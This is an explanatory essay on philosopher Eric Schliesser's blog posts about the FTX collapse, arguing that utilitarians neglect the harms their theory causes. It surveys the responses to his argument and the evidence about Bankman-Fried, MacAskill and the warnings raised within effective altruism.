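# Eric Schliesser on the FTX collapse and effective altruism

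## Schliesser, effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Eric Schliesser is a historian of philosophy and political theorist at the University of Amsterdam. On 13 November 2022, two days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, he published a blog post, *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022). FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the richest supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to make money in order to give it away. Schliesser argued that utilitarians do not study the harm done in the name of their theory, and that MacAskill was drawing the wrong lesson from Bankman-Fried's conduct. Between late November and March 2023, he wrote six more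 posts, on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

Schliesser received his doctorate in philosophy from the University of Chicago in 2002 and has been a full professor at the University of Amsterdam since April 2015, according to the university's register entry *prof. dr. E.S. Schliesser, 1971*. His chair is in political science, with political theory as its special field. He previously worked at Syracuse, Leiden and Ghent. His University of Amsterdam profile lists publications on Newton, Huygens, Spinoza, Berkeley, Hume, Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy, an eighteenth-century French philosopher of sympathy. His monograph on Smith came out in 2017. He was a visiting fellow at Tulane University in New Orleans in 2025–26. *Eric Schliesser*, a profile from the Murphy Institute, which hosted him there, describes how an interest in the Chicago school of economics drew him to the methods and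 political role of economists as experts.

Schliesser's interest in experts is relevant to his FTX post. Historians of economics are used to seeing theories go wrong when they become policy, and Schliesser included economic and government policy "gone awry" in his list of utilitarian failures. He also thought that historians of economics, among them David Levy, Sandra Peart and Thomas Leonard, had done more than philosophers to examine such cases.

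Schliesser posts daily on his own blog, Digressions and Impressions, and also writes for Crooked Timber, where the FTX post appeared. Crooked Timber is a long-running group blog by academics, most of them on the political left, and has an active comment section. The post drew 72 comments, and Schliesser answered some of them.

### The moral ideas

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which John Q (2026), in the later Crooked Timber post *Utilitarianism*, defines as the view that the best actions or policies are those with the best consequences. Utilitarians add that the best consequences are those that maximise some aggregate of individual happiness or wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham set out the classic version of the theory in the late eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth. Some utilitarians apply this test to each act separately, while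 others apply it to general rules of conduct. On the simplest version, a lie or a theft is wrong only because of its effects, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify it.

"Aggregate" wellbeing can mean everyone's total wellbeing or the average. For a population of fixed size, the two methods rank the options identically, but they can rank them differently when a decision changes how many people will exist. Ten people at a wellbeing of 8 have a total of 80, and twenty people at a wellbeing of 5 have a total of 100, so the larger group has a higher total but a lower average. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with such comparisons, plays a large part in MacAskill's book.

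Effective altruism grew out of utilitarian thinking about world hunger. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so, however far away the sufferers live. The philosopher Alice Crary, in her hostile account *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), names MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord as the movement's founders and dates its beginnings to just over a decade earlier. The movement first focused on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals on factory farms. By Crary's figures, groups with ties to it came to direct more than 400 million dollars a year.

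The movement differed from ordinary charity in using statistics to compare ways of spending money. Even critics grant that this did some good. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, an article from soon after the collapse, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein credit it with real improvements, including unconditional cash transfers to poor people. Supporters also don't have to be utilitarians. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, published that same month on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, pointed out that one can coherently want to do the most good while accepting firm limits on how to do it. Schliesser's FTX post was aimed mainly at utilitarianism and only partly at the movement, and the two are easy to confuse.

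Earning to give, an idea that came out of the effective altruism movement, means choosing a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Proponents argue that a graduate who goes into finance may be able to pay the wages of several charity workers instead of doing the work of one. If the graduate turned the finance job down, the bank would hire somebody else, who would probably give much less away. The argument depends on the job doing little harm, or at least no more than the next applicant would have done in it.

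Longtermism developed later. MacAskill defines it as the view that improving the very long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Bramble (2023) quotes this definition in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* and warns that it sounds more modest than it is. MacAskill argues that future people count morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people alive now can make their lives go better. Táíwò and Stein describe this as extending an older idea, that where people are born should not affect how much they matter, to when they are born. Most people would accept something like this about their grandchildren, but longtermists have in mind thousands or millions of years. Over such spans, people not yet born could so outnumber the living that a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction might seem to outweigh a great deal of present suffering. This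 reasoning has led longtermists to fund work on pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried was in his third year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill. In the usual account, which Daily Nous took from the news site Vox, Bankman-Fried said over lunch that he wanted to devote his career to animal welfare, and MacAskill persuaded him that he could achieve more by earning a great deal and donating it. About ten years later, Schliesser called the lunch "by now mythical". Both admirers and critics of MacAskill have told the story many times.

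Bankman-Fried took the advice. He traded securities at the Wall Street firm Jane Street, then worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies with its own and borrowed money, and in 2019 he founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange holds customers' deposits, lets customers trade with one another and earns fees on the trades. It should not bet with the deposits. Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, and Alameda traded on FTX.

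Táíwò and Stein put Bankman-Fried's fortune before the collapse at 16 billion dollars, and they think his reputation as an effective altruist helped to attract investors. Part of the money went to charity through the FTX Foundation. Its best-known arm, the FTX Future Fund, made grants to longtermist projects. It opened in February 2022 and had committed well over 100 million dollars by the autumn. MacAskill was on its team, so by then his connection with Bankman-Fried went well beyond a conversation with a student.

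FTX collapsed in less than two weeks. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created. The token would be nearly worthless if FTX failed, so Alameda was much weaker than it looked. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, but it could not pay them because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda. FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and the next day FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down.

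Nobody had brought charges when Schliesser wrote his post, and he was careful about the facts. He wrote of a benefactor who had "probably" committed fraud and theft, and of an "apparent ponzi scheme", meaning a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. In a footnote he allowed that it may have been "just simple theft or gambling with other people's money". The footnote has proved more accurate than the main text. Police in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022. At his trial in New York the following autumn, prosecutors built their case on the secret use of customers' deposits, and three of his closest colleagues testified against him. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024.

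Bankman-Fried appealed, and a federal appeals court in New York heard the case in November 2025. His lawyers argued that Kaplan had wrongly kept the jury from hearing evidence that FTX had the assets to repay its customers. His family and supporters had also been seeking clemency, but President Trump told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that he did not intend to pardon him.

### The posts and where Schliesser stood

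Schliesser wrote the FTX post in response to the news and to a Twitter thread in which MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried. By 24 November he had written a second piece, on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit's 1984 book, which MacAskill regards as the starting point of modern population ethics. Several readers then told him he should read *What We Owe the Future*, published that summer, and he wrote about it in instalments as he read.

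Schliesser began the six-part series with *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) on 24 November. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) followed two days later, and *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) on 5 December. After a break over the new year, he turned to population ethics in the fourth part, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023), on 13 January. The fifth must have followed within days, since he later recalled pausing the series in mid-January. In the last part, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), on 3 March, he explained that he had paused because most of his remaining objections concerned genuine uncertainty or the foundations of ethics, and he doubted that many readers outside the field would care about them.

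At the start of his posts on the book, Schliesser said he would ignore the good that effective altruists had done outside longtermism. He would also ignore MacAskill's association with Bankman-Fried, about which he had already said what he wanted to say, though he reminded readers that the movement had "directly benefitted from fraud". He returned to FTX once, in the fourth post, where he quoted Singer on the difficulty of weighing the good and the harm that earning to give had done. Apart from that, his objections to the book do not depend on FTX.

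Schliesser is an unusual critic of effective altruism because he declared his sympathy for it. In the FTX post he described himself as "actually a fan of effective altruism, albeit a critic of long-termism". He seems to have meant he was a fan of the movement's work outside longtermism, which includes older causes such as global poverty. In his first ground rule he called that work "mostly wonderful stuff" that deserved no cynicism. Crary, by contrast, has written against effective altruism as a whole, and Táíwò and Stein think its culture invites capture by the rich. Schliesser also praised utilitarianism as a beautiful and systematic theory, and he found MacAskill's questions interesting and admired the range of his historical examples. When the economist John Quiggin, a fellow contributor to Crooked Timber, dismissed longtermism in the comments as "crazy stuff", Schliesser replied that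 parts of the philosophy behind it were very good.

He was not hostile to finance in general, either. "By CrookedTimber standards I am a friend of markets," he wrote, directly after saying that Bankman-Fried's own account of his business should have alarmed the people around him. Crooked Timber is a left-wing blog, so the claim is a limited one, but it fits what he has written since. In a 2025 post against tariffs, Schliesser wrote as a self-described skeptical liberal and objected that tariffs limit people's ability to shape their own lives. His other writing gives little support to the idea that he used FTX as a pretext to attack capitalism.

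Schliesser called the post a "rant" in both its title and its text, and he pointed readers to his "more judicious scholarship and blogging" on the same subject. The label suits the post, which covers two centuries of utilitarian history in a few paragraphs and mentions eugenics and imperialism without working through either case. The original version quoted a footnote from a paper on eugenics by the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote to Schliesser to complain of misrepresentation. Schliesser removed the passage on 18 November. He still thought the footnote's wording could support his reading, but he accepted that this reading did no justice to what Anomaly had meant, and he noted that his argument did not depend on the passage.

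## The charge that utilitarianism does not study its own harms

Most of Schliesser's FTX post is about the history of philosophy, and he discusses FTX only near the end. He wrote that philosophers occasionally stop reading old books and start again with a new method, citing Hobbes, Descartes, Bentham, Frege and Carnap, and he admired the results. But he complained that utilitarians have become careless about their own past, which is dangerous in people who set out to change the world.

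### The argument

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, and since nobody can change the past, they ask which option leads to the best future. Schliesser argued that studying the theory's history therefore looks to them like a waste of time, and may even look like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting effort already spent influence a decision about what to do next. He made exceptions for a few philosophers, including Bart Schultz, who has written about the less attractive parts of the tradition. But he thought that most work on utilitarianism's past was narrow or came from scholars who were not developing the theory, and that Kantians and virtue ethicists looked after their history better.

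Ignoring history also makes utilitarianism easy to take up. A newcomer can learn a few clear principles and start applying them almost at once, which Schliesser called a recruiting advantage. As a side effect, people who take the present as given tend to work through existing institutions, "say by making lots of money trading in crypto-currency", rather than fight entrenched injustices through politics.

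Schliesser wrote that utilitarianism had been involved in coercive eugenics, imperialism (which Bentham rejected and Mill defended), and various failed economic and government policies. He said that when utilitarians look into such cases, they blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong kind of utilitarianism, and never ask whether something in utilitarian thinking itself causes trouble when people put it into practice.

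Schliesser concluded that mainstream utilitarians have not seriously studied their own inductive risk. Philosophers of science use this term for the risk of harm from accepting a claim that turns out to be wrong. A regulator who wrongly accepts that a drug is safe may poison thousands of people, so she should demand stronger evidence than a geologist needs to date a rock. He applied the idea to moral theories, since people who accept one may do harm because it is mistaken or because they use it badly. He wanted utilitarians to make the study of such harm "endogenous to the practice", a routine part of their own work, rather than leave it to outside historians.

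Other moral philosophers neglect this too, but Schliesser found it especially odd in utilitarians, for whom "tracking inductive risk just is tracking consequences". A Kantian who thinks lying is wrong whatever the results can consistently say that the bad effects of Kantian teaching are no evidence against Kant. But under utilitarianism, the consequences of writing a book or advising a student determine whether someone should have done it.

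A commenter called MisterMr thought the charge refuted itself. We call eugenics and imperialism disasters because they made people miserable, he wrote, so "utilitarianism wins again!" But Schliesser can accept that standard and still make his argument, because teaching people to maximise happiness could reduce happiness, even if happiness is all that matters. The argument therefore can't show that utilitarianism is false, but if it succeeds, it shows that utilitarians are neglecting something their theory requires.

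Schliesser thought the neglect stranger still because utilitarians keep returning to esoteric morality, the idea that it may be right to act on a principle that one should not teach or admit in public. Sidgwick discussed it in the nineteenth century. For example, a politician might do the most good by secretly breaking a promise, but a public rule that politicians may break promises whenever it helps would destroy trust in all of them. How much deception to allow then depends on the consequences, including those of being found out, and Schliesser thought this question badly needed an analysis of inductive risk. If utilitarians may hide their principles, outsiders also can't simply trust their public support for honesty, a problem Schliesser only hinted at when he left others to judge how sincere MacAskill's anger at Bankman-Fried was.

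In the comments, a reader named Fergus wrote that he had never understood why esoteric morality is supposed to count against utilitarianism. He argued that nobody can calculate all the effects of every choice, so utilitarians sensibly follow rules of thumb, as everybody else does. Another commenter, Matt, replied that this missed the objection, which concerns an elite that knows the true morality and teaches everyone else a simpler one. Fergus had already allowed that secretive rule by such an elite could be sinister, but doubted that anybody much defends it. He was wrong, since Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek had published a defence of esoteric morality in 2010.

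### An invented example

Schliesser gave no figures, but an example with made-up numbers shows what he was asking utilitarians to study. Suppose a movement persuades 1,000 people to earn to give, and each donates 1 million dollars, for a total of 1 billion dollars. Suppose also that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing a fraud that costs other people 8 billion dollars. On average there will be one such fraud, so the expected harm is 8 billion dollars, eight times the donations. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to 0.8 billion dollars and the movement does more good than harm. The expected harm equals the donations when the chance is 1 in 8,000.

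The movement could not easily tell from its own experience which of the two risks it faced. The chance that none of the 1,000 commits a fraud is about 37% at the higher risk and about 90% at the lower one, so a record without fraud would be only weak evidence that the risk was low. To estimate the risk, the movement would have to study what happened to other people in similar positions in the past. Utilitarians can use that information even though the costs of past disasters may be sunk.

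The example treats a stolen dollar and a donated dollar as equally important. If a donated dollar does ten times as much good as a stolen dollar does harm, the break-even risk becomes 1 in 800, and even the higher risk is worth taking. The example also assumes that none of these frauds would have happened anyway. Some recruits would have gone into finance without encouragement, and the people who would otherwise have taken the remaining jobs might have been no more honest. A proper study would count only the extra risk that the movement creates.

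If the one recruit in 1,000 who commits fraud would not have done so without the advice, the harm counts against the advice, even if the motive was plain greed. Inductive risk in this sense arises from spreading an idea among many people, even if most of them are careful and honest.

### Eugenics and Allen Buchanan's paper

Schliesser's best example of the kind of study he wanted was *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, a 2007 paper in which the philosopher Allen Buchanan asked what had gone wrong in eugenics. Negative eugenics aimed to stop people whom eugenicists thought unfit from having children. In the United States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it meant encouraging or forcing people to be sterilised, and the "unfit" included people who were poor, mentally ill or drunkards. Buchanan argued that ethics must include what he called social moral epistemology, the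 comparative study of how well institutions produce and pass on the beliefs that people rely on in moral judgements. A person's sympathy may fail, for instance, if respected experts have taught him that some races are not fully human.

Buchanan's paper is awkward evidence for Schliesser's charge, because it does not mainly blame utilitarianism. Buchanan described the usual lesson of eugenics as "More Kant, less Bentham!" and rejected it. He argued that eugenicists could believe in individual rights and still think that an emergency overrode them, that society was defending itself against a threat, or that some people lacked the moral status to have full rights. His explanation relies heavily on false beliefs and the institutions that spread them, yet Schliesser accused utilitarian insiders of hiding behind explanations such as "the circulation of false beliefs". Schliesser seems to have noticed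 the difficulty, because he wrote that Buchanan gave utilitarianism every benefit of the doubt, and that even if Buchanan was right, there was more inductive risk to account for.

Phil Reed, a participant in a 2020 online discussion of the paper, did not accept that Buchanan had cleared utilitarianism. He objected that the argument for overriding rights in an emergency is itself utilitarian. He also thought Buchanan had shown only that eugenics was compatible with a belief in rights, not that such beliefs played a prominent role in it.

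Utilitarians seem to have been on both sides of the history of eugenics, which further complicates the example. In an essay for the online economics library Econlib, David Levy and Sandra Peart, historians of economics whom Schliesser recommended, describe eugenicists as opponents of the nineteenth-century utilitarian economists, who counted everyone's happiness equally. W. R. Greg, an early eugenicist, complained that human sympathy kept the weak alive and blocked natural selection. But Levy and Peart also show that many later economists took up eugenic ideas, including Arthur Pigou, whose welfare economics owed a good deal to utilitarianism.

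Schliesser's post only listed the disasters he attributed to utilitarianism. A Daily Nous commenter, JTD, pointed out that almost any moral theory sometimes requires weighing costs and benefits, and that public health officials do it whatever their moral views. To blame utilitarianism for a disaster, a critic has to show that the people responsible accepted the theory as a guide to everything, and that a different theory would have stopped them. JTD complained that Schliesser had given no such details, and the complaint is fair on eugenics and economic policy. Mill is a stronger example for Schliesser. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he defended despotism over "barbarians" as long as it improved them. He was also one of utilitarianism's main authors, so nobody can dismiss him as a practitioner who misunderstood it.

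Schliesser also claimed that hardly anybody had taken up Buchanan's paper. He wrote that some of his own articles on long-dead philosophers had more citations. The University of Arizona's record for *Institutions, beliefs and ethics* lists 25 Scopus citations, a modest number for a paper published in 2007. The most serious response Schliesser had found was by the bioethicist Katrien Devolder. He summarized it as "this time is different", because modern liberal eugenics does not use coercion. The deleted passage on Anomaly had been a further illustration at this point in the post. In its place, Schliesser wrote only that Buchanan's paper had received little scholarly attention.

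The post does not mention some existing discussion of this issue. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, returned to the subject and proposed virtues to guard people against the predictable ways morality gets subverted. *Epistemic inertia and epistemic isolationism*, a reply to Buchanan, questions whether applied ethics needs his addition and how it would work in practice, given how slowly religious believers and philosophers change their minds. Both seem to be about the methods of applied ethics in general, so they do little to answer Schliesser's complaint about utilitarians.

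### Three replies from philosophers

Justin Weinberg, the philosopher who edits Daily Nous, asked what Schliesser considered dangerous about utilitarian thought, since Schliesser never says in the post. Weinberg suggested that philosophers have developed sophisticated forms of consequentialism that respect rights or rely on rules, but that these are hard to explain, so "over-the-counter basic utilitarianism" spreads instead. He then offered utilitarians the defence that crude versions of every moral theory spread. Crusaders killed people because they thought God had commanded it, and nobody expects believers to give up God for that reason.

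This defence works against the claim that bad followers refute a theory, but less well against Schliesser, who asked whether utilitarians count the harm their followers do. If philosophers can predict that the crude version will spread, its effects are among the foreseeable consequences of promoting the theory. Weinberg's comparison does weaken the suggestion that utilitarianism is unusually harmful. To support that suggestion, Schliesser would need evidence about the followers of other theories. Sashas, a commenter at Crooked Timber, similarly wrote that the skeletons Schliesser mentioned belong to every philosophical tradition. Schliesser had partly conceded this at the end of his post, where he remarked that philosophy as a profession always assumes its own hands are clean.

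The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo replied in the comments on Daily Nous that utilitarians already deal with inductive risk under other names. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person should choose. A direct utilitarian tries to work out which act has the best consequences. An indirect utilitarian thinks that people who try this will often miscalculate or deceive themselves, and would do more good by following rules or cultivating good habits.

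Schliesser overstated this charge. Utilitarians have long argued about whether trying to follow their theory would defeat its purpose, and Parfit discussed the problem at length in *Reasons and Persons*. But in these arguments they usually reflect on how people are likely to behave, using invented cases to help them, and rarely use the record of what utilitarians did when they had power. Schliesser could still say that utilitarians have hardly begun to measure the risk, even though Mintz-Woo's reply shows that they have a theory of it.

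Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, defended ordinary moral rules on utilitarian grounds. Suppose a trader becomes convinced that stealing from his customers would do more good than harm. Chappell argued that most people who have reached such a conclusion were wrong, and that the trader should treat this as evidence that he is wrong too. Once he does, the theft no longer looks beneficial even by his own calculation. Another commenter, Billy, had found it paradoxical to treat honesty as important in itself while believing that it matters only for its effects. Chappell answered that utilitarians need not pretend honesty is important in itself, because reasons based on effects can be extremely strong.

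This is a good answer for a utilitarian who is willing to doubt himself, but it depends on a factual claim about how often people who break rules for the greater good are mistaken. The best evidence for that claim would be the history Schliesser wanted utilitarians to study, so he and Chappell disagree less than they seem to. A Crooked Timber commenter who defended effective altruism went further than Chappell, reporting a general consensus within the movement that utilitarianism is bad for humans because they underestimate the harm they are excusing. If so, effective altruists had drawn a practical lesson about inductive risk well before FTX fell. Schliesser acknowledged that they had tried to learn from failed projects, but he thought this was not enough because it did not teach them when utilitarianism "is likely to make one a danger to innocent others".

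### Whether utilitarian reasoning caused the fraud

Several readers thought FTX was the wrong example. Fergus wrote that the worst utilitarian disasters left plenty of written evidence of the reasoning behind them. In this case, he wrote, there had "just been a bit of crypto fraud", which needed no special explanation. Trader Joe, a commenter, considered it simple theft. Weinberg also thought maximising utility did not appear to explain the collapse.

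These objections are partly beside the point, because Schliesser had written "I am not implicating utilitarianism in the apparent ponzi scheme". But in the sentence just before, he had criticised MacAskill for treating the problem as one of Bankman-Fried's integrity "and not the underlying tool", meaning utilitarianism. It is hard to see how utilitarianism could be the underlying problem if it played no part in what happened. Schliesser may have meant that it did not lead Bankman-Fried to steal, but that utilitarian advice helped put him in a position to do so. That would make the two statements consistent and fit the invented example, in which the motive for the fraud makes no difference. He does not say this in the post, though, and his only reply in the comments, to John Quiggin, came before anyone had raised the matter.

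The best-known evidence for a connection comes from the economist Tyler Cowen's January 2022 interview with Bankman-Fried, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in Bentham's sense. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about the average outcome of a gamble and not about how widely the outcomes vary. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance that a second Earth would appear somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything would vanish.

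Bankman-Fried noted that the second Earth would add less if people from the first would have settled that planet anyway, and he wondered how anybody could know that the offer was real. Those caveats aside, he did not turn the game down. Each round has a 51% chance of doubling the value and otherwise destroys everything, so it multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times what it was at the start, but all of it comes from a roughly 1 in 840 chance of winning every round and ending up with 1,024 Earths. In every other case, nothing survives. Cowen compared the game to the St. Petersburg paradox, a gamble with an infinite expected value that hardly anybody would pay much to play, and suggested that it would end in nonexistence. "Well, not necessarily," Bankman-Fried replied, saying that it might also lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

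Schliesser did not discuss this exchange in his post. The philosopher Avram Hiller brought it up in the comments on Daily Nous and said it foretold disaster. He thought Bankman-Fried had run his companies as if he were playing Cowen's game, which was bound to end in bankruptcy eventually. He traced this to features of classical utilitarianism, including its risk neutrality and its refusal to ignore very small probabilities, and urged utilitarians to decide which of them to give up. He also blamed factors unrelated to moral theory, such as Bankman-Fried's youth and the lack of a wiser board. Schliesser's argument would still apply if every utilitarian were cautious, because it is about what happens when a movement spreads the theory, whereas Hiller's is about how an individual utilitarian makes decisions.

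An answer to a puzzle on a podcast is weak evidence of how someone runs a business, but Judge Kaplan took this attitude seriously. At the sentencing he described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continued. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, put the remark next to the passage from his own interview with Bankman-Fried. But a taste for risk would explain reckless trading better than it explains theft. To take customers' money for the greater good, Bankman-Fried also had to believe that the ordinary rule against stealing had exceptions.

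Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and many people took this to mean that he had never believed in effective altruism. The philosopher Eden Lin pointed out that Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried of an earlier conversation, in which he had said that one should not do unethical things for the greater good. Lin thought he was calling only that claim a front, and Weinberg updated his article to call this reading plausible, though other commenters disputed it. If Lin was right, Bankman-Fried had been practising something close to esoteric morality, stating a principle in interviews that he did not hold himself to.

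Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, gave stronger evidence at the trial in October 2023. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing could be justified within the theory. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had reasons to blame him, but her account fits what he had said in public. The claim that his moral views had nothing to do with the fraud is harder to defend now than it was in November 2022. Even Fergus had partly changed his mind within a day, after reading more about Bankman-Fried.

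None of this proves that he acted because of the theory. As Fergus had observed, a man who shifts customers' money expecting to do good with it reasons in much the same way as one who expects to enjoy it, and both expect no harm to come of it. But Ellison's testimony is relevant to Chappell's defence of ordinary rules, since it suggests that Bankman-Fried knew of such arguments and rejected them. One conviction isn't enough to establish how many other people who take up utilitarianism will do the same, which is a question about inductive risk.

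Schliesser does not seem to have become more certain. After the sentencing, the philosopher Leif Wenar published an attack on effective altruism in *Wired* under a headline that called for putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) called it one of two "mighty takedowns" of the movement, but he also called the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's critical response to Wenar "rather sensible".

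## Leaders, donors and warnings in effective altruism

Schliesser wrote much less about the effective altruism movement than about utilitarianism. His criticism of the movement's leaders takes up a few sentences near the end of the FTX post and an aside in the posts on the book. But these claims are about what particular people did and knew, so they are easier to check against later reporting than his claims about moral theory.

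### MacAskill's thread

MacAskill posted his Twitter thread on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's senior managers had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda, and he promised to apologise if new information cleared them. If they had, he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He wrote that the movement had for years stressed honesty, integrity and ordinary moral limits, and he linked to earlier warnings against "ends justify the means" reasoning, some of them in his own book. He wrote that Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above such considerations.

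Schliesser correctly complained that the thread did not mention MacAskill's own part in the story, the lunch at which he had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give. Schliesser also picked out MacAskill's admission that worries about people misusing the movement's ideas had once seemed to him "speculative and unlikely". Schliesser thought such harms had already happened, so he took the remark as a sign of how much utilitarians had forgotten.

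Schliesser was less fair about that sentence. He did not quote the next one, in which MacAskill wrote that he had probably been wrong. MacAskill left out the lunch, but he admitted that FTX owed some of its goodwill to ideas he had spent his career promoting, and wrote that he was ashamed if that goodwill had laundered fraud. Schliesser was writing two days after the bankruptcy, which was too early to predict so confidently that MacAskill would "undoubtedly manage to learn no serious lesson at all."

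The thread also left out an exchange that Schliesser did not mention. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, reports that Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

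In April 2024 MacAskill published longer reflections on FTX and wrote that he was horrified to have introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism. Schliesser had looked for this acknowledgement about seventeen months earlier.

### The box

Schliesser thought Bankman-Fried's description of his business on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast, in April 2022 should have alarmed his associates. The finance columnist Matt Levine had asked Bankman-Fried to explain yield farming, which means earning a return by lending cryptocurrency or depositing it with an online service. The exchange is in Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned*.

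Bankman-Fried began by describing a company that builds a box that does nothing. Anyone can put a cryptocurrency into the box, receive an IOU, and later exchange the IOU for the same cryptocurrency. The company then creates a new token, X, whose holders can vote on what to do with any profits from the box, although there is no particular reason to expect any. Each day the company gives X tokens to depositors in proportion to their deposits.

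Levine thought that, from first principles, the tokens should be worth nothing. Bankman-Fried called this reasonable and suggested perhaps 180 dollars, for the five minutes it would take to set up the box. In practice, he said, people on Twitter would get interested and the market would value the tokens at 20 million dollars. If the box held 100 million dollars and gave away 16 million dollars' worth of tokens a year, depositors would earn 16% a year. Trading firms would notice the return and put in more money, until the box held 200 million dollars.

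Other people then see 200 million dollars in the box and conclude that it must be good. The tokens look cheap at 20 million, so buyers push their value up to 130 million. At that price the yearly giveaway is worth 104 million dollars, a return of 52% on the money in the box (Bankman-Fried said about 60%). Traders add another 300 million, which makes the box look even better, "and then everyone makes money," as Bankman-Fried put it.

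The depositors' returns come from people who buy the tokens, and those buyers profit only if somebody else later pays more. Levine summed up Bankman-Fried's position as "I'm in the Ponzi business and it's pretty good." Bankman-Fried answered that this view had a "depressing amount of validity." He then said that people could also profit by borrowing against the tokens. A borrower who thinks the tokens are worth less than the loan can keep the dollars and let the lender keep the tokens. Bankman-Fried clearly understood how people could turn an overvalued token into real money, though he was not talking about FTT, the FTX token on which Alameda relied.

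Schliesser called this a description of what Bankman-Fried "was up to", which is not quite right, because Bankman-Fried was explaining a common industry practice and FTX itself earned money from fees. Later in the episode, transcribed in Odd Lots' *Sam Bankman-Fried and Matt Levine on How to Make Money in Crypto*, he said he had been "a little facetious" and that the biggest services claimed to be more than a box. He also guessed that sophisticated firms might have made more from farming than from trading, and he owned such a firm. But nobody could have learned from the podcast that customers' deposits were going to Alameda.

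John Quiggin, who had been denouncing Bitcoin for years, warned against too much hindsight in the comments on Schliesser's post. He wrote that Bankman-Fried's openness about the Ponzi side of crypto was public knowledge, but that people in crypto assume all financial assets work this way, even ordinary currencies. Banks, journalists and politicians had kept treating crypto as a source of real assets. The podcast's view had changed by November 2022, when the description of Odd Lots' *Matt Levine on the Collapse of FTX and Alameda* called the April conversation "a huge red flag".

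Bankman-Fried, the movement's richest donor, had explained in the interview how traders make money from a worthless product at the expense of whoever buys last. His friends could hardly have concluded from this that he was stealing, but the case for earning to give depends on the job doing little harm. Peter Dorman, another commenter, wrote that utilitarians should weigh the harm done in getting rich against the good done by giving the money away. Fergus, who knew the movement well, replied that some of its organisations had revised their lists of the best earning-to-give careers to account for the harm different professions do. If so, those organisations already had a reason to look again at Bankman-Fried's business, and the interview gave them a stronger one.

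### The warnings

Some leaders of the movement had heard much worse about Bankman-Fried in private. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* appeared five days after Schliesser's post, and TIME's longer account followed in March 2023. TIME relied on documents and interviews with seven people, some of them unnamed.

Alameda began as an effective altruist project. Bankman-Fried founded it with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half of the profits. Two donors from the movement provided its first funding. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

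Within months Mac Aulay and other managers wanted Bankman-Fried out. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. She said Bankman-Fried did not distinguish between the firm's own funds and its trading capital. In early April 2018 four executives confronted him at the Berkeley office, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that he would "distort the truth for his own gain". He left the room without answering and turned them down the next day. All four resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left too.

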